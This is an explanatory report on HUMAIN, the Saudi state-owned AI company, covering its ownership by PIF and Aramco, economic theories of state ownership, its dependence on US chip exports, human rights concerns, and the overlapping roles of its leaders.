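# HUMAIN: Saudi Arabia's State-Owned AI Company

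## HUMAIN, the Saudi sovereign wealth fund and the meaning of state ownership

HUMAIN is a Saudi artificial intelligence company that runs data centres, sells cloud services, develops AI models and builds applications for government and industry. Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman launched it on 12 May 2025. Its first owner was the Public Investment Fund (PIF), Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund, which the crown prince chairs. Since November 2026, PIF has held 51% of the shares and Aramco, the state oil company, has held the other 49%.

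Saudi Arabia's sovereign wealth fund created HUMAIN, so there were no private owners to buy out. The best-known AI developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, began as private organisations, and debates about governments and AI are usually about whether a state should regulate such a company, buy a stake in it or take it over.

### The fund behind the company

A sovereign wealth fund is a pool of public money that a government invests for a return. In *Sovereign Wealth Funds and Foreign Policy*, a study for the German Institute for International and Security Affairs, Roll (2026) distinguishes these funds from central banks, which hold reserves mainly to steady the currency, and from pension funds, which save for the people who paid in. About a hundred sovereign wealth funds exist, with just under $15 trillion in total. The traditional kind, which Kuwait's fund still resembles, mostly buys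 securities abroad. By contrast, PIF had about 76% of its assets inside Saudi Arabia in 2023, and it founds companies as well as buying shares in them.

For most of its history, PIF did little of this. According to Roll (2019), in *A Sovereign Wealth Fund for the Prince*, the kingdom set it up in 1971 under the Finance Ministry to lend to public enterprises. PIF was meant to support young companies through their first years and then withdraw, but it stayed and became a silent partner in a string of state companies, such as the chemicals and metals group SABIC. The central bank, meanwhile, managed most of the country's oil surpluses and kept them largely in fixed-interest investments, above all US government bonds.

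The collapse in oil prices in 2014 and King Salman's accession in early 2015 changed this. Oil sales had been supplying more than 90% of government revenue, and the budget gap that followed the collapse came close to $100 billion at its widest. Salman promoted his son Mohammed, who became chair of a new economic cabinet, the Council of Economic and Development Affairs. In March 2015 the government moved PIF from the Finance Ministry to that council. On 25 April 2016, Mohammed announced Vision 2030, a plan to make public finances and living standards independent of oil exports. PIF was to pay for much of it and become the largest sovereign wealth fund in the world, with $2 trillion by 2030. Its staff grew from about 40 people to 450 by the end of 2018.

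The Public Investment Fund's *PIF Strategy 2026 — 2030* (2026) puts the fund's assets at $150 billion in 2015 and more than $900 billion at the end of 2025, spread over more than 220 companies. FTI Consulting (2026), which distributes PIF's material in the United States, reported that PIF had revenue of $120 billion and a net profit of $17 billion in 2025. The sixfold growth in assets is a poor guide to how well PIF invests, because the state has given the fund cash and state-owned assets. In 2023, for example, it transferred a 4% stake in the oil company Aramco, worth about $78 billion.

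The government says the fund is meant to diversify the economy by bringing in new industries, new revenue, foreign investment and the know-how that comes with it. Roll argued in 2019 that the motive was power. He pointed out that before 2015 the government itself had seen no economic need for a sovereign wealth fund, and he argued that PIF's main effect would be to give the crown prince direct access to public money, which he could use to buy loyalty at home and support abroad. That is partly an inference about motive, and Roll is more careful in his 2026 study, where he grants that direct evidence of political steering in any single investment is hard to find and that some scholars think the worry is overblown. The lines of authority are less open to dispute. The crown prince chairs both PIF and the economic council it reports to, and no parliament oversees either body.

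### How PIF creates a company

Under the Public Investment Fund Law, PIF may set up companies in Saudi Arabia or abroad, alone or with a partner. The commerce ministry must approve any new Saudi company, which is then subject to the Companies Law. But where PIF owns more than half of a company's capital, PIF's board may write exemptions from that law into the company's founding documents. PIF's 51% stake in HUMAIN is still above that threshold.

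The king appoints PIF's board by royal order for renewable five-year terms, and the law reserves the chair for the head of the economic council. The board sets the rules for how PIF nominates and appoints its representatives on company boards, and sets their pay, rights and duties. According to PIF, a committee of its managers proposes the candidates and reviews their performance after appointment. PIF established 103 companies between 2017 and May 2025, including an airline and a video game group.

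PIF's 2026–2030 strategy sorts its holdings into three portfolios: one for financial returns, one for large strategic holdings, and one, the Vision Portfolio, for building up whole sectors of the Saudi economy. HUMAIN belongs to the Vision Portfolio, in a group for advanced manufacturing and innovation that also covers vehicles, biologics and aerospace parts. PIF thus treats HUMAIN as industrial policy, but also expects it to earn money.

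### What existed before HUMAIN

The Saudi state was already in the AI business in 2025, through at least three bodies.

The Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA), a government agency, first developed ALLaM, the family of Arabic language models that HUMAIN later adopted.

Before HUMAIN, PIF wholly owned another AI company, the Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI), which it established in 2021. PIF's portfolio page, *Saudi Company for Artificial Intelligence*, describes SCAI as its arm in AI and emerging technology, meant to serve smart cities, energy, healthcare and financial services. HUMAIN's remit includes three of those four fields. PIF transferred SCAI to HUMAIN during 2025, and SCAI (2025) replaced its website with a notice announcing "more than a merger" and a link to the new owner. HUMAIN was therefore PIF's second attempt at a national AI company in four years, this time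 focused mainly on data centres and chips.

The oil company Aramco also had a technology subsidiary, Aramco Digital, and a data centre with 19,000 chips from the American designer Groq, built for inference (running a finished model to answer users' requests). In February 2025 Aramco announced another $1.5 billion to expand the data centre. Middle East AI News' *Aramco to merge AI assets with HUMAIN* described Aramco as the country's largest investor in AI, which would make HUMAIN the smaller of two state-backed AI businesses when it launched. In October 2025 Aramco and the Public Investment Fund agreed in outline to combine their AI programmes in HUMAIN (Public Investment Fund, 2025), and Aramco's purchase of its 49% stake in HUMAIN followed from that agreement.

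HUMAIN is therefore only partly a start-up. Much of what it took over in its first eighteen months had belonged to other arms of the Saudi state. PIF promised that the change would improve coordination, but one company may not coordinate better than three. Although separate bodies duplicate one another's work, a government can compare them, and it loses that ability when it merges them.

### The launch of 12 May 2025

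The Public Investment Fund announced HUMAIN in *HRH Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI powerhouse* (2025), giving it the job of operating and investing "across the artificial intelligence (AI) value chain as a unified operating company". HUMAIN was to bring together the country's data centre projects, buy hardware, speed up the use of AI, create intellectual property at home, and attract skilled people and investors. Its target sectors were energy, healthcare, manufacturing and financial services. The crown prince became chairman, and Tareq Amin became chief executive.

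The business has four lines, which the Saudi Gazette later set out:

- data centres, the buildings, power and cooling in which AI chips run;
- cloud platforms, through which customers rent computing capacity instead of buying chips;
- models, beginning with ALLaM;
- applications, the finished tools that ministries and companies use.

Engineers call such a company "full-stack" because each line depends on the one before it. Few AI developers try to do all four. OpenAI and Anthropic became known for their models and have rented much of their computing capacity from others. Owning every layer appeals to a state that wants to depend on foreign firms as little as possible, but the chips at the bottom of the stack still come from abroad.

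The launch was well timed, coming the day before President Trump arrived in Riyadh for an investment forum attended by the heads of Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Tesla. HUMAIN used the occasion to announce its first chip deals. FTI Consulting, which represents PIF in the United States, sent the release to a contact on the morning of the launch with a covering note that presented it as preparatory reading for the president's trip.

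*Saudi Arabia wants to build its post-oil future with massive AI data centers* (Goldman, 2025) includes two outside observers' accounts of the kingdom's aims. Andrew Leber, a political scientist at Tulane University, thought the Saudi leadership believed Silicon Valley's claims about AI and expected early investment to bring sizeable non-oil income. He added that a country embedded in American AI production becomes harder for Washington to ignore. Martin Makaryan, a policy analyst at Johns Hopkins, put more weight on regional standing. He thought Riyadh knew it could not catch up with the United States or China and wanted to lead the Middle East, above all in Arabic-language models.

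These accounts are compatible, and both come from outside observers in the week of the launch. If Leber is right, HUMAIN fails if it never turns a profit, whereas on Makaryan's account it could lose money for years and still give the crown prince most of what he wanted.

### Owning, controlling and taking over

*Full state ownership* means that the state, directly or through bodies it owns, holds all or nearly all of a company's shares. SCAI was a clear example, since PIF held every share and the state owns PIF. HUMAIN is now a slightly less clear one, because private investors hold a small share of Aramco. Much weaker arrangements are also called public ownership. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government a stake* (Moon, 2026) relays a Financial Times report that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was suggesting a 5% government stake in each leading American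 developer. A stake of that size would give the public a share of the profits but almost no say in the companies' decisions.

*Nationalisation* is the state's takeover of a privately owned company. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) proposes an American case, turning both companies into government agencies that produce AI as a public good. HUMAIN is fully state-owned but was never nationalised. The difference affects what one can learn from HUMAIN, because a takeover brings problems (compensation, lawsuits, staff departures) that HUMAIN never faced.

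Shares mostly give an owner what economists call *residual control rights*, the right to decide whatever laws and contracts leave open. Suppose HUMAIN signs a contract for chips that fixes the price and the delivery date but doesn't specify whether a hospital or a ministry gets to use them first. The owner decides that through the directors it appoints. The more a technology changes, the less anyone can write into a contract beforehand, and the more these rights matter. This is the main reason to think that owning an AI company differs from regulating one. A regulator has to foresee a problem, or at least catch it, and then find a rule that covers it, while an owner can just give an instruction.

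Ownership also changes how a company treats its losses. A firm that expects the state to cover its losses has a *soft budget constraint*, and less reason to avoid them. For example, a state-owned company with a half-empty data centre may keep ordering chips when a private one would have lost its lenders. Such a rescue is possible in the Saudi case because PIF may lend to its companies and the state may appropriate money to PIF. The fund also says that financial returns are "not the only measure of performance", which makes a loss easier to excuse. None of this shows that HUMAIN has a soft budget constraint. Fortune (2026) reported in September that the company was turning to outside investors while the kingdom reined in its spending. HUMAIN would have less reason to seek outside investors if it were sure of unlimited public money.

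The last term, *end state*, means the lasting arrangement between governments and leading AI developers once AI has become very powerful. For example, private companies could operate under strict licences, or the government could own the developers outright.

Some people expect the second. In 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, predicted that the US government would eventually run a programme to build artificial general intelligence, modelled on the Manhattan Project. In June 2026 Fortune (2026) reported that Alex Karp, the head of the defence software company Palantir, had been telling other technology executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* says that the dispute earlier that year between the US Department of War and Anthropic over military uses of AI had already brought the subject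 to people outside specialist circles. It also warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. That seems right, since a government can gain considerable control over a company through contracts, orders and security rules without buying shares.

These are predictions and warnings, some from people with business before the government, and they concern leading American AI companies. HUMAIN is not a leader in the field, and its owner is an absolute monarchy. Still, it began under the state ownership that Karp and Aschenbrenner expect others to end up with, and it has now operated for a year and a half, long enough to leave a record of what a state does with an AI company it owns from the start. How much that record reveals about full state ownership as an end state is an open question. PIF does not describe public ownership as permanent. Its strategy for 2026 to 2030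 is to bring private capital into its companies and move mature ones towards "market-led expansion".

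## Four views of what HUMAIN shows

People disagree about what HUMAIN shows. Its owner and managers present it as the quickest way for a country to build an AI industry. Others see it as a customer of American chip companies, and one that Washington could cut off. A debt adviser expects it to need investors besides the state, and human rights researchers worry about the power it gives the crown prince. Few of them are answering one another, and some were writing about PIF, or about state companies in general, before HUMAIN existed. Economists have worked out parts of each argument in more detail.

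### What changes when the state is the owner

Hart, Shleifer and Vishny asked in *The Proper Scope of Government* (1997) when a government should provide a service itself and when it should pay a private contractor. If contracts could cover every case, the choice would make no difference, because the government could write the same duties into a contractor's agreement or an employee's. Because contracts leave gaps, it matters who holds the residual control rights, which are the rights to decide what the contract doesn't cover. The paper's main example is a prison.

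In their model, a manager can work on cutting costs (effort e) or on improving quality (effort i). Cutting costs saves c(e) but lowers quality by b(e), as when a prison hires cheaper guards. Work on quality adds β(i), net of its cost. No contract can specify these changes in advance, so they need the owner's approval, and the manager and the government split evenly whatever they have to bargain over. Society would want the manager to maximise

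c(e) − b(e) + β(i) − e − i.

A private contractor who owns the facility can cut costs without asking and keep all the savings. For better quality he has to negotiate a higher price with the government, so he gets half the gain. He maximises

c(e) + ½β(i) − e − i.

A government employee needs approval for everything, and the government could replace him and still use some of his ideas. If λ is the share of the gains that depends on his staying, he maximises

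½λ[c(e) − b(e) + β(i)] − e − i.

The contractor ignores the harm b(e), so he cuts costs too far. The employee takes the harm into account but keeps so little of any gain that he does too little of both kinds of work. Private provision therefore always costs less, but its quality can be better or worse. State ownership is better when cost-cutting does a lot of damage that contracts can't prevent, and either new ideas matter little or employees have nearly as much reason to pursue them as contractors do.

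AI looks like a poor candidate for state ownership on those terms because it depends so heavily on new ideas. Shleifer, writing alone, made innovation central to a broader case against state ownership, and added that governments can pursue many social goals through contracts and regulation. The 1997 model doesn't fit HUMAIN exactly, because it covers services that only the government buys, and HUMAIN also sells to companies. Hart and colleagues found the case for private ownership even stronger where customers can judge quality and switch suppliers. The model also assumes that the government acts in the public interest, which HUMAIN's critics would not accept.

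The state's stake in a company can also vary. In *Leviathan in Business*, Musacchio and Lazzarini (2012) drew on earlier research to compare companies with the state as majority owner, companies with the state as minority owner or lender, and companies with only private owners. The comparison uses ratings based on their judgement rather than on measurements.

| | State majority | State minority | Private owners |
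|---|---|---|---|
| Managers whose goals differ from the company's | High | Moderate | Low |
| State's capacity to coordinate the economy | High | Moderate | Low |
| Favours for politically connected businesses | Moderate | High | Low |
| Ease with which new firms enter and weak ones close | Low | Moderate | High |

Favouritism is highest in the middle column because private owners have a reason to cultivate politicians when the state funds their companies. HUMAIN has two state owners, so it belongs in the column for state majorities.

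Two years later, in *Reinventing state capitalism*, Musacchio and Lazzarini (2014) declined to rank the arrangements overall. In a review of the same title, Stuenkel (2015) quotes their view that state companies have a place in the economy "if certain key contingencies are present". Their earlier paper lists conditions that favour majority state ownership: skilled managers whom politicians leave alone, competition, capital markets too thin for private investors to supply the money, and a purpose beyond profit. Much of the argument over HUMAIN is about whether Saudi Arabia meets conditions like these.

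### State ownership works

Yasir al-Rumayyan, PIF's governor, made the simplest case at HUMAIN's launch when he said that AI would consume a lot of energy and that Saudi Arabia was "the global leader when it comes to fossil fuel energy and renewable energy". Mohammed Soliman, an analyst at the Middle East Institute in Washington, quoted al-Rumayyan and largely agreed in *Saudi Arabia’s AI ambition, and what it means for the United States* (2025). He thought the kingdom's oil, its growing renewables and perhaps a civilian nuclear programme could power computing cheaply and at scale. He described the Saudi plan as selling that computing to emerging markets in Africa and Asia.

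Cheap energy explains why someone would build data centres in Saudi Arabia, but the argument for state ownership rests on coordination. A data centre needs land, power lines, chips, loans and customers at roughly the same time. The power company doesn't want to run a line to a site with no tenant, lenders want to see customers, and customers want to see a working building. Each has good reason to wait for the others, and if they all wait, nobody builds. Economists' remedy is a "big push", in which the government makes the complementary investments together. Musacchio and Lazzarini describe the same problem for a processing plant, which attracts private owners only once raw materials and transport are cheap.

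The Saudi state can influence most of these at once, since it owns the fund and the oil company behind HUMAIN and runs the ministries that might become its customers. The consultancy Alvarez & Marsal listed the government's cloud-first policy for public bodies as one of three forces driving demand for Saudi data centres, according to *Saudi’s Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026) in Fortune. It also found that the kingdom had room to add capacity, with 12 watts of data centre capacity per person, compared with about 50 in the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE).

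HUMAIN's planned $10 billion venture fund follows the same logic. Tareq Amin, the chief executive, said it would back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for part of their computing or to setting up a workforce in the country. "We don't do passive investments," he said. Soliman called this "industrial policy in a venture wrapper". Unlike an ordinary venture fund, HUMAIN has a reason to turn away a good start-up that rents its chips abroad, because it also has data centres to fill.

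HUMAIN's managers make a similar case for data. In Arab News' *How Saudi Arabia’s Humain is pushing Arabic AI to the global frontier* (2025), Yaser Al-Onaizan, the deputy chief executive, said that good Arabic training text was scarce and HUMAIN had built its own system for collecting and checking it. More than 600 subject experts took part. The company also keeps its infrastructure in the kingdom, under Saudi law, to reassure ministries and businesses with sensitive records.

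The usual reply is that state companies waste money, and Musacchio and Lazzarini accept that majority state-owned companies usually do worse than private ones. But there are exceptions, and several are in the Gulf. In *Defying the resource curse*, Hertog (2010) tried to explain why some Gulf monarchies had highly profitable, well-managed state companies when theory predicted the opposite. He credited these countries' lack of any history of populist mass mobilisation and their rulers' considerable freedom in economic policy. Musacchio and Lazzarini also give an American exception. Around the Second World War, the US government took over the local subsidiaries of enemy countries' companies, and these performed about as well as private firms in the same industries. The government had kept the technical managers and appointed boards that supervised without meddling.

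None of this requires the state to own all of a company. Musacchio and Lazzarini point out that the coordination argument doesn't explain why a government would take a majority stake when it could lend money or buy a smaller stake. *Leviathan as a minority shareholder* (Inoue, Lazzarini and Musacchio, 2013) found that minority state stakes in Brazil raised returns and investment at companies that had good projects but were short of finance, although the effect was smaller for members of business groups. HUMAIN's supporters would therefore have to show that it does better than a private company with some state money behind it, as well as better than an unaided market.

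### Ownership is not control

On one view, the real power over an AI company belongs to whoever supplies its chips and base models (existing models that a developer adapts) and whoever licenses them. American companies design the chips HUMAIN wants, and the US Commerce Department decides, through export licences, whether they may go to Saudi Arabia. HUMAIN's owner can decide which ministry uses a chip first only after HUMAIN has obtained it.

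Soliman comes closest to applying this to HUMAIN. He was also director of AI and compute infrastructure at the consultancy McLarty Associates when he spoke to Hancock in September 2026. In that conversation he compared HUMAIN with G42, an Emirati AI company backed by the sovereign wealth fund Mubadala. The United States had recently put the UAE in group A:5, countries that its export rules treat more favourably, so G42 could buy advanced chips without a licence. That permission would end in 2027 unless G42 changed its structure. Bloomberg had reported that G42's executives were in early talks with American companies about selling a majority stake.

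For both companies, Soliman said, "outside capital and a possible American majority are how they keep this valuable access". Saudi Arabia did not yet have the A:5 designation, and he thought HUMAIN was bringing in investors partly to prepare for a similar deal with Washington. If he is right, American licensing policy is already affecting who will own a Saudi state company.

The stronger claim that Washington controls HUMAIN comes from applying the general theory of contracts to the company, and Soliman did not make it. Hart and colleagues noted that the right to use a facility may matter more than legal title to it. If a government owns a prison but sells a company the right to run it for several years, the company holds the residual control rights for those years. By the same reasoning, a licence that restricted who could use HUMAIN's chips would take away some of the owner's rights without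 affecting its shareholding.

Models raise a similar problem. Governments that pay for "sovereign AI" want data, models and computing under national control. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (Bondarenko, Lushnei and colleagues, 2025), a survey written with Ukraine in mind, lists reducing reliance on foreign technology among the main priorities of national AI strategies. It also reports that countries either build models from scratch or adapt existing ones such as Meta's Llama. A country that adapts a foreign model still depends on its developer for the next one, unless it can switch to another developer's model.

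The power to refuse HUMAIN something is much weaker than control of the company. Washington can block a shipment, but it can't tell Amin which ministry to serve or choose his successor. A developer can't easily take back a model that HUMAIN has already downloaded. The dependence is also partly mutual. In 2025 Soliman described the Gulf as a "swing region" between the United States and China, and warned that its alignment with Washington was not guaranteed. In Hart and colleagues' model, how two sides divide a gain depends on what each would have if the talks failed. Washington's power over HUMAIN therefore depends on what else HUMAIN could buy, and from whom.

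### State ownership is a first stage

HUMAIN was preparing for an initial public offering, a company's first sale of shares to the public, 16 months after its launch, according to Arab News' *From launch to IPO* (2026). Amin said in October 2025 that he wanted to list the company in Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, who heads debt and capital advice for the Middle East and Africa at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that the plan was "a funding-discipline decision as much as a monetization one", since PIF had told its companies to rely less on state funding. He expected a listing to bring permanent capital, audited accounts and a public record that would make borrowing cheaper.

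Alvarez & Marsal estimated that Saudi Arabia's AI and cloud expansion would need up to $42 billion by 2030, $32 billion of it debt, even if only about half of the announced data centre capacity gets built. The firm sells advice on raising such money, so it has an interest in the estimate. Soliman's point about chips also supports bringing in outside investors, because he thinks they would help HUMAIN in its dealings with Washington as well as with funding.

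A more general theory of state companies comes from János Kornai, the Hungarian economist who named the soft budget constraint. He studied socialist firms, which kept asking for more materials and machines because a bad investment could not ruin them. Musacchio and Lazzarini add that managers of state companies don't have to fear a hostile takeover. They cite a study of Indonesian firms by Ann Bartel and Ann Harrison, in which state ownership seemed to cause problems only where the government also supplied finance or shielded the firm from foreign competition. If that holds for HUMAIN, PIF could keep its shares and still get a disciplined company, provided it stopped funding the company. There is also some evidence for listing. Nandini Gupta found that Indian state companies improved their sales, profits and productivity after selling minority stakes on the stock market.

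However, private funders only impose discipline if they can lose their money. A bank that lends to HUMAIN because it trusts the Saudi state to step in has no more reason to check the business plan than PIF had. Davis raised a separate problem with the timing. A listing in 2029 would bring in public investors in the middle of construction, with most of HUMAIN's capital spending still to come.

Investors would also want protection from the majority owner. A co-author of Musacchio and Lazzarini, writing on Columbia Law School's CLS Blue Sky Blog (2013), called government intervention the biggest threat to minority shareholders in listed state companies, and argued that such companies last when public checks restrain the government as well as the managers. In HUMAIN's case, PIF's power to grant exemptions from the Companies Law could weaken those checks.

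It's also unclear what the next stage would be. Davis did not say that PIF would give up control, and Soliman mentioned an American majority only as a possibility. Musacchio and Lazzarini used Aramco in 2012 as an example of full state ownership. It has since listed in Riyadh, but the state and PIF still own almost all of it. So its investment in HUMAIN, which closed at the start of November according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026), is hardly outside capital. If HUMAIN listed as Aramco did, it would have to publish more, but the same people would stay in charge.

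### State ownership concentrates political power

In November 2024, six months before HUMAIN's launch, Human Rights Watch published *The Man Who Bought the World*, a 95-page report on PIF and its chairman. Joey Shea, the group's Saudi Arabia researcher, said that Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman had "unchecked control" of the fund. To show how that control can affect a company the fund owns, the report describes Sky Prime Aviation, an airline the state transferred to PIF during the crown prince's 2017 "anti-corruption" arrests. In 2018 Saudi agents flew to Istanbul on two of the airline's planes and murdered the journalist Jamal Khashoggi.

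PIF's board may not be an effective check on the crown prince. Human Rights Watch (2024) wrote that he had made major investments over the protests of directors and advisers, and had gone straight to the king when the board opposed him. Al-Rumayyan described something similar in a 2022 interview. According to *Saudi Public Investment Fund is ultimately controlled by King Salman*, by the Saudi human rights group ALQST, he said that the king can overrule a board majority if the chairman disagrees with its decision.

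Less has been written about HUMAIN itself, and most of it concerns the future. The Gulf Centre for Human Rights' *In the "AI race" human rights should not be left behind* (July 2025) warned that language models affect what people can find out and how they understand events, and that people could use them for smear campaigns. The group expected investment in HUMAIN to restrict civic life further unless proper safeguards were in place. When HUMAIN announced a partnership with the French developer Mistral, the Human Rights Foundation's *AI for Individual Rights newsletter* asked whether "sovereign AI" would also strengthen the state's capacity for surveillance and censorship.

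*US-Saudi AI Deal and the Dangers of AI Surveillance in Saudi Arabia* (2025), by ADHRB, a rights group that works on the Gulf, says the kingdom had passed no law limiting the use of AI and had issued only unenforceable guidelines. Duaa Dhainy of the European Saudi Organization for Human Rights told Computer Weekly that she feared the state would use AI to target human rights defenders, as it had already used other software to spy on activists. She was speaking about Saudi AI in general, not HUMAIN.

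None of these warnings documents an abuse by HUMAIN. State ownership probably makes it harder for a company to refuse government demands, though a sceptic could argue that it may change little, because a government this powerful can make demands of private companies too. A foreign company can refuse and leave the country, but the Saudi state appoints the people who oversee HUMAIN's managers, and a manager who refuses can lose their job.

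Hart and colleagues did consider governments that don't act in the public interest. In their model, corrupt politicians privatise too much, because a buyer who will control the asset can afford a bigger bribe. Politicians who want to reward supporters keep too much in state hands, where they can give out jobs and money more easily. Both cases are about money and have little bearing on surveillance or censorship. But in those areas too, whether residual control rights serve the public depends on who holds them.

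Rights researchers want to judge HUMAIN by more than what it builds. Hertog credited the success of Gulf state companies partly to rulers' freedom in economic policy, and Human Rights Watch objects to the lack of checks on those rulers. That objection gets stronger if HUMAIN succeeds, because success would give the crown prince new power, while failure would give him little.

### Where the views part

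One person can hold several of these views, and Soliman's remarks support three of them. They lead to different expectations on six points.

- Who controls the company. If HUMAIN's managers and PIF's board make the important decisions, it looks more like the well-run Gulf companies that Hertog studied. If the crown prince can override them whenever he likes, Shea's description of PIF fits HUMAIN too.
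- Whether it gets compute, meaning working chips in powered buildings. Coordination by a single owner should produce these faster than private developers manage, and announcements don't count.
- Who can withhold chips. The case against equating ownership with control is strong if Washington can stop HUMAIN's growth or set terms for it, and weaker if HUMAIN can buy comparable chips elsewhere.
- Whether it can build models. A state that has capital and Arabic data but still has to start from a foreign model has gained less independence than Al-Onaizan suggests.
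- Whether the state keeps paying. Davis expects PIF's companies to rely on it less. HUMAIN has begun to raise money elsewhere, including the $667 million in Arab News' *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure* (2026), but what matters is whether the lenders could lose it.
- Who can check it. Auditors and shareholders could catch waste, and a listing might bring both. Stopping HUMAIN from helping the state to spy on its critics would take a court, a regulator or a press that the crown prince does not control.

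## Who owns HUMAIN and who controls it

PIF owned all of HUMAIN for almost eighteen months and now shares it with Aramco, a listed company with private investors, which holds nearly half the shares. The deal changed HUMAIN's ownership much more than its control, because the state and PIF own almost all of Aramco, and the two men at the top of PIF also chair HUMAIN and Aramco.

### From one shareholder to two

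PIF first enlarged HUMAIN in 2025 by transferring SCAI, the older state AI company, to it. PIF owned both companies outright, so it didn't have to negotiate a price, and the state still owned 100% of the combined business.

Aramco's involvement was more complicated because the company has other shareholders. On 28 October 2025, PIF (2025) announced that it and Aramco had signed a non-binding term sheet, which outlines a deal without obliging either side to complete it. Aramco would take "a significant minority stake", PIF would keep the majority, and both would put AI assets and staff into HUMAIN. They gave no percentage or price, and still had to sign final contracts and get regulators' approval.

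The deal took a year and closed on 1 November 2026. A wholly owned Aramco subsidiary now holds 49% of HUMAIN. According to the joint announcement, reproduced in *Saudi Aramco acquires 49% of HUMAIN with $2.6 billion cash injection* (Abdel Azim, 2026), Aramco is contributing about 9.9 billion riyals ($2.6 billion) in cash during 2026, plus "AI, compute, and digital assets". The cash goes to HUMAIN, which can use it to build, so PIF has not cashed out.

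The $2.6 billion is a small sum for Aramco. Its *Annual Report 2025* puts cash from operations that year at $136.2 billion, or about $2.6 billion a week.

It is less clear which assets moved. The obvious candidate is the Groq inference centre, which began as a partnership that Aramco Digital announced at an AI summit in Riyadh, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Progress in Building World's Largest Inferencing Data Center in Saudi Arabia*. When Aramco and PIF signed the term sheet, Middle East AI News named Aramco Digital and the Groq centre as the relevant assets, but added that Aramco and PIF had given no details of what would move. The two named no assets at the closing either, so the transfer of the Groq centre remains unconfirmed. HUMAIN may not need to own the centre to use Groq's technology, since it had already announced its own partnership with Groq in October 2025.

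Aramco also has stakes in AI companies abroad. Its venture funds have backed the Chinese model developer Zhipu AI, the Korean chip designer Rebellions and the American cloud company Together AI, according to Al-Eqtisadiah's *أرامكو تدخل "هيوماين" بخبرة سبقت طفرة الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2026), an analysis in a Saudi business daily. The newspaper cautioned that HUMAIN does not automatically gain any right to use these companies' technology. It expected HUMAIN to benefit from Aramco's contacts and market knowledge.

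### How much of HUMAIN the state owns

The *effective state share* counts what the state holds through other companies as well as what it holds directly. PIF belongs entirely to the state, so its 51% counts in full. Aramco's 49% counts only to the extent that the state owns Aramco. If s is the part of Aramco that the government and PIF hold between them, then

effective state share = 0.51 + 0.49s.

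Invezz's *Saudi Aramco's profit falls 12% in 2025, announces $3B buyback* (2026) gives the government nearly 81.5% of Aramco directly and PIF another 16%. That makes s about 0.975, and

0.51 + 0.49 × 0.975 = 0.988.

The state therefore owns about 98.8% of HUMAIN. Private investors own the other 1.2% through their Aramco shares and can't sell it without selling those shares.

| Owner | Through PIF's 51% | Through Aramco's 49% | Total |
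|---|---|---|---|
| PIF | 51.0% | 7.8% | 58.8% |
| Government, directly | 0% | 39.9% | 39.9% |
| Private investors in Aramco | 0% | 1.2% | 1.2% |

The figures are rounded. The state's share of HUMAIN barely depends on the exact size of its stake in Aramco. Even if the government sold another tenth of Aramco to private investors, the state would still own about 94% of HUMAIN.

These percentages show who would receive HUMAIN's profits, but at a shareholders' meeting PIF can cast 51% of the votes and Aramco's subsidiary can cast 49%. Private investors in Aramco have no vote there because they don't hold HUMAIN shares themselves.

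PIF's majority is also thin. If HUMAIN issued new shares equal to just over 2% of the existing ones and PIF bought none of them, PIF would drop below half. The state as a whole would still own nearly everything, but PIF would lose the majority that lets its board exempt HUMAIN from parts of the Companies Law. Selling that many new shares or more to outsiders, including through the planned public listing, would therefore force PIF to either put in more money or give up that power.

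### What the price implies

PIF and Aramco published no valuation of HUMAIN with the announcement. Nor did one appear in the account of Aramco's third-quarter statement in Xinhua's *Saudi Aramco's adjusted net income up 9 pct in Q3* (2026), which repeats the cash figure and mentions a transfer of assets. It is possible to work out a minimum from the terms. If $2.6 billion buys 49% of a company, the whole company is worth

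2.6 / 0.49 = $5.3 billion.

This is the value after the deal, so it includes the $2.6 billion that Aramco is paying in. It leaves out the assets that Aramco is contributing. If those are worth A billion dollars, the value becomes

(2.6 + A) / 0.49,

and every extra $1 billion of assets adds about $2 billion. For example, Al-Eqtisadiah reported that Aramco planned in 2023 to invest $1.9 billion in Aramco Digital over three years. If Aramco had spent all of that, and had handed HUMAIN assets worth exactly what they cost, HUMAIN would be worth about $9.2 billion. That is only an illustration, because nobody outside the two companies knows how much of Aramco Digital moved, and computing hardware loses value quickly.

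The estimate has a more basic problem. A share price is evidence of value when the buyer and seller each want the best deal for themselves, but here the same state owned all of HUMAIN and nearly all of Aramco, the buyer. Aramco may have paid a fair price, but if it overpaid, perhaps because the government wanted HUMAIN to have the cash, HUMAIN could be worth less than the estimated minimum of $5.3 billion.

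### The people in charge

The crown prince chairs both PIF and HUMAIN and is also prime minister (Argaam, *Crown Prince launches HUMAIN as global AI leader*, 2025). Most state companies have a ministry or holding company between the ruler and the managers. At HUMAIN, the head of government chairs the board himself, so he can exercise control through it directly.

Yasir al-Rumayyan headed PIF and chaired Aramco, the two parties to the HUMAIN deal. *Board of Director*, a page from the Indian conglomerate Reliance Industries, lists him as a PIF board member since 2015, the fund's governor since 2019 and the chairman of Aramco. Yazeed Al-Humied, a deputy governor under al-Rumayyan, spoke for PIF in the announcement. Amin Nasser, Aramco's chief executive, who answers to the board al-Rumayyan chairs, spoke for Aramco.

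In *Chairman's message*, Al-Rumayyan described the planned deal to Aramco's shareholders as a way "to unlock new value creation opportunities" in industrial AI. He named PIF as the other party but didn't mention that he runs it, though his role there is public knowledge. A chairman with posts on both sides of a deal is badly placed to assure investors that the price is right, and PIF and Aramco did not say in their announcement whether he took part in either side's decision.

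The overlap extends to management. Tareq Amin ran Aramco Digital before he became HUMAIN's chief executive, according to LEAP's *Tareq Amin*, a profile from the Riyadh technology conference. Aramco Digital formed its partnership with Groq under him. He knows what Aramco built and who built it, which probably helps in combining the two businesses, but he is also unlikely to be the hardest critic of the quality of Aramco's assets.

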